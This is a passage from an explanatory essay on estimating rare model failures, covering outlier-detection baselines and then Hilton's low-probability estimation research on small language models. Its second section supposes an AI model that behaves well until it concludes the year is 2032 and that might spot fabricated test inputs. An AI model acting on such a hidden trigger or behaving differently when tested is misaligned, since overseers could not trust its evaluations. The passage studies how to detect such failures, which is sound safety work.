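Accepting predictions at random would give about 30%, so the isolation forest was mostly no better than chance, and on house prices it was worse. In one example, the random forest undervalued a house by about $551,000. The isolation forest classed the house as ordinary, while Locus gave a bound of about $555,000.

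Modelling the loss directly helped on most datasets, though hardly at all on student achievement. The widening changed the results by less than two points on every dataset, sometimes for the worse. Barreto and colleagues designed the widening for empty regions, but few test examples were in such regions because they came from the same distribution as the rest of the data. The experiments therefore do not show whether the widening helps there.

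### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that no practical number of trials would reveal them. By the earlier formula for clean records, a billion trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in a billion. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) argues that such failures still matter because a change in the inputs can make them much more common. He proposes estimating their probability in AI models by inspecting the model itself.

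His example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testing for this failure would require inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in fake newspaper articles. We might instead look inside the model and find the part that checks the date.

Inspecting a model could also reveal a failure even if no one has found an input that causes it. Suppose the failure requires three internal signals to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the signals are independent, all three coincide on one input in a trillion, so a billion trials would have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. But each signal would be active about 100,000 times in those trials, so someone who understood how the model combines them could estimate the risk by multiplying their frequencies.

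This works only if the cause of the failure is inside the model we inspect. A kernel smoother fitted to the 204 trials contains only their inputs and outcomes, so inspecting it would not show whether the action fails at input 3. We would have to examine whatever carries out the action, such as the robot or its control program.

Hilton and his colleagues tested several estimation methods on language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking a particular word or word fragment as the most likely continuation, which happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model about a billion times.

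Of the methods tested that use the model's internals, the best splits the final internal state for each input into two parts and recombines the parts across inputs. A thousand inputs thus give a million artificial states to check, on the assumption that the two parts vary independently. This method worked better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

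The comparison is not a clean test of inspection, because the recombination method used only the last layer and importance sampling also used some internal information (gradients). Hilton still expects methods that use the model's structure to perform better eventually, and conjectures that they can match random sampling on any quantity if they are given the relevant structure. By October 2025, his group had an algorithm that outperformed sampling for a one-layer network with random weights and was still working on deeper ones. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the algorithm would have to find first.
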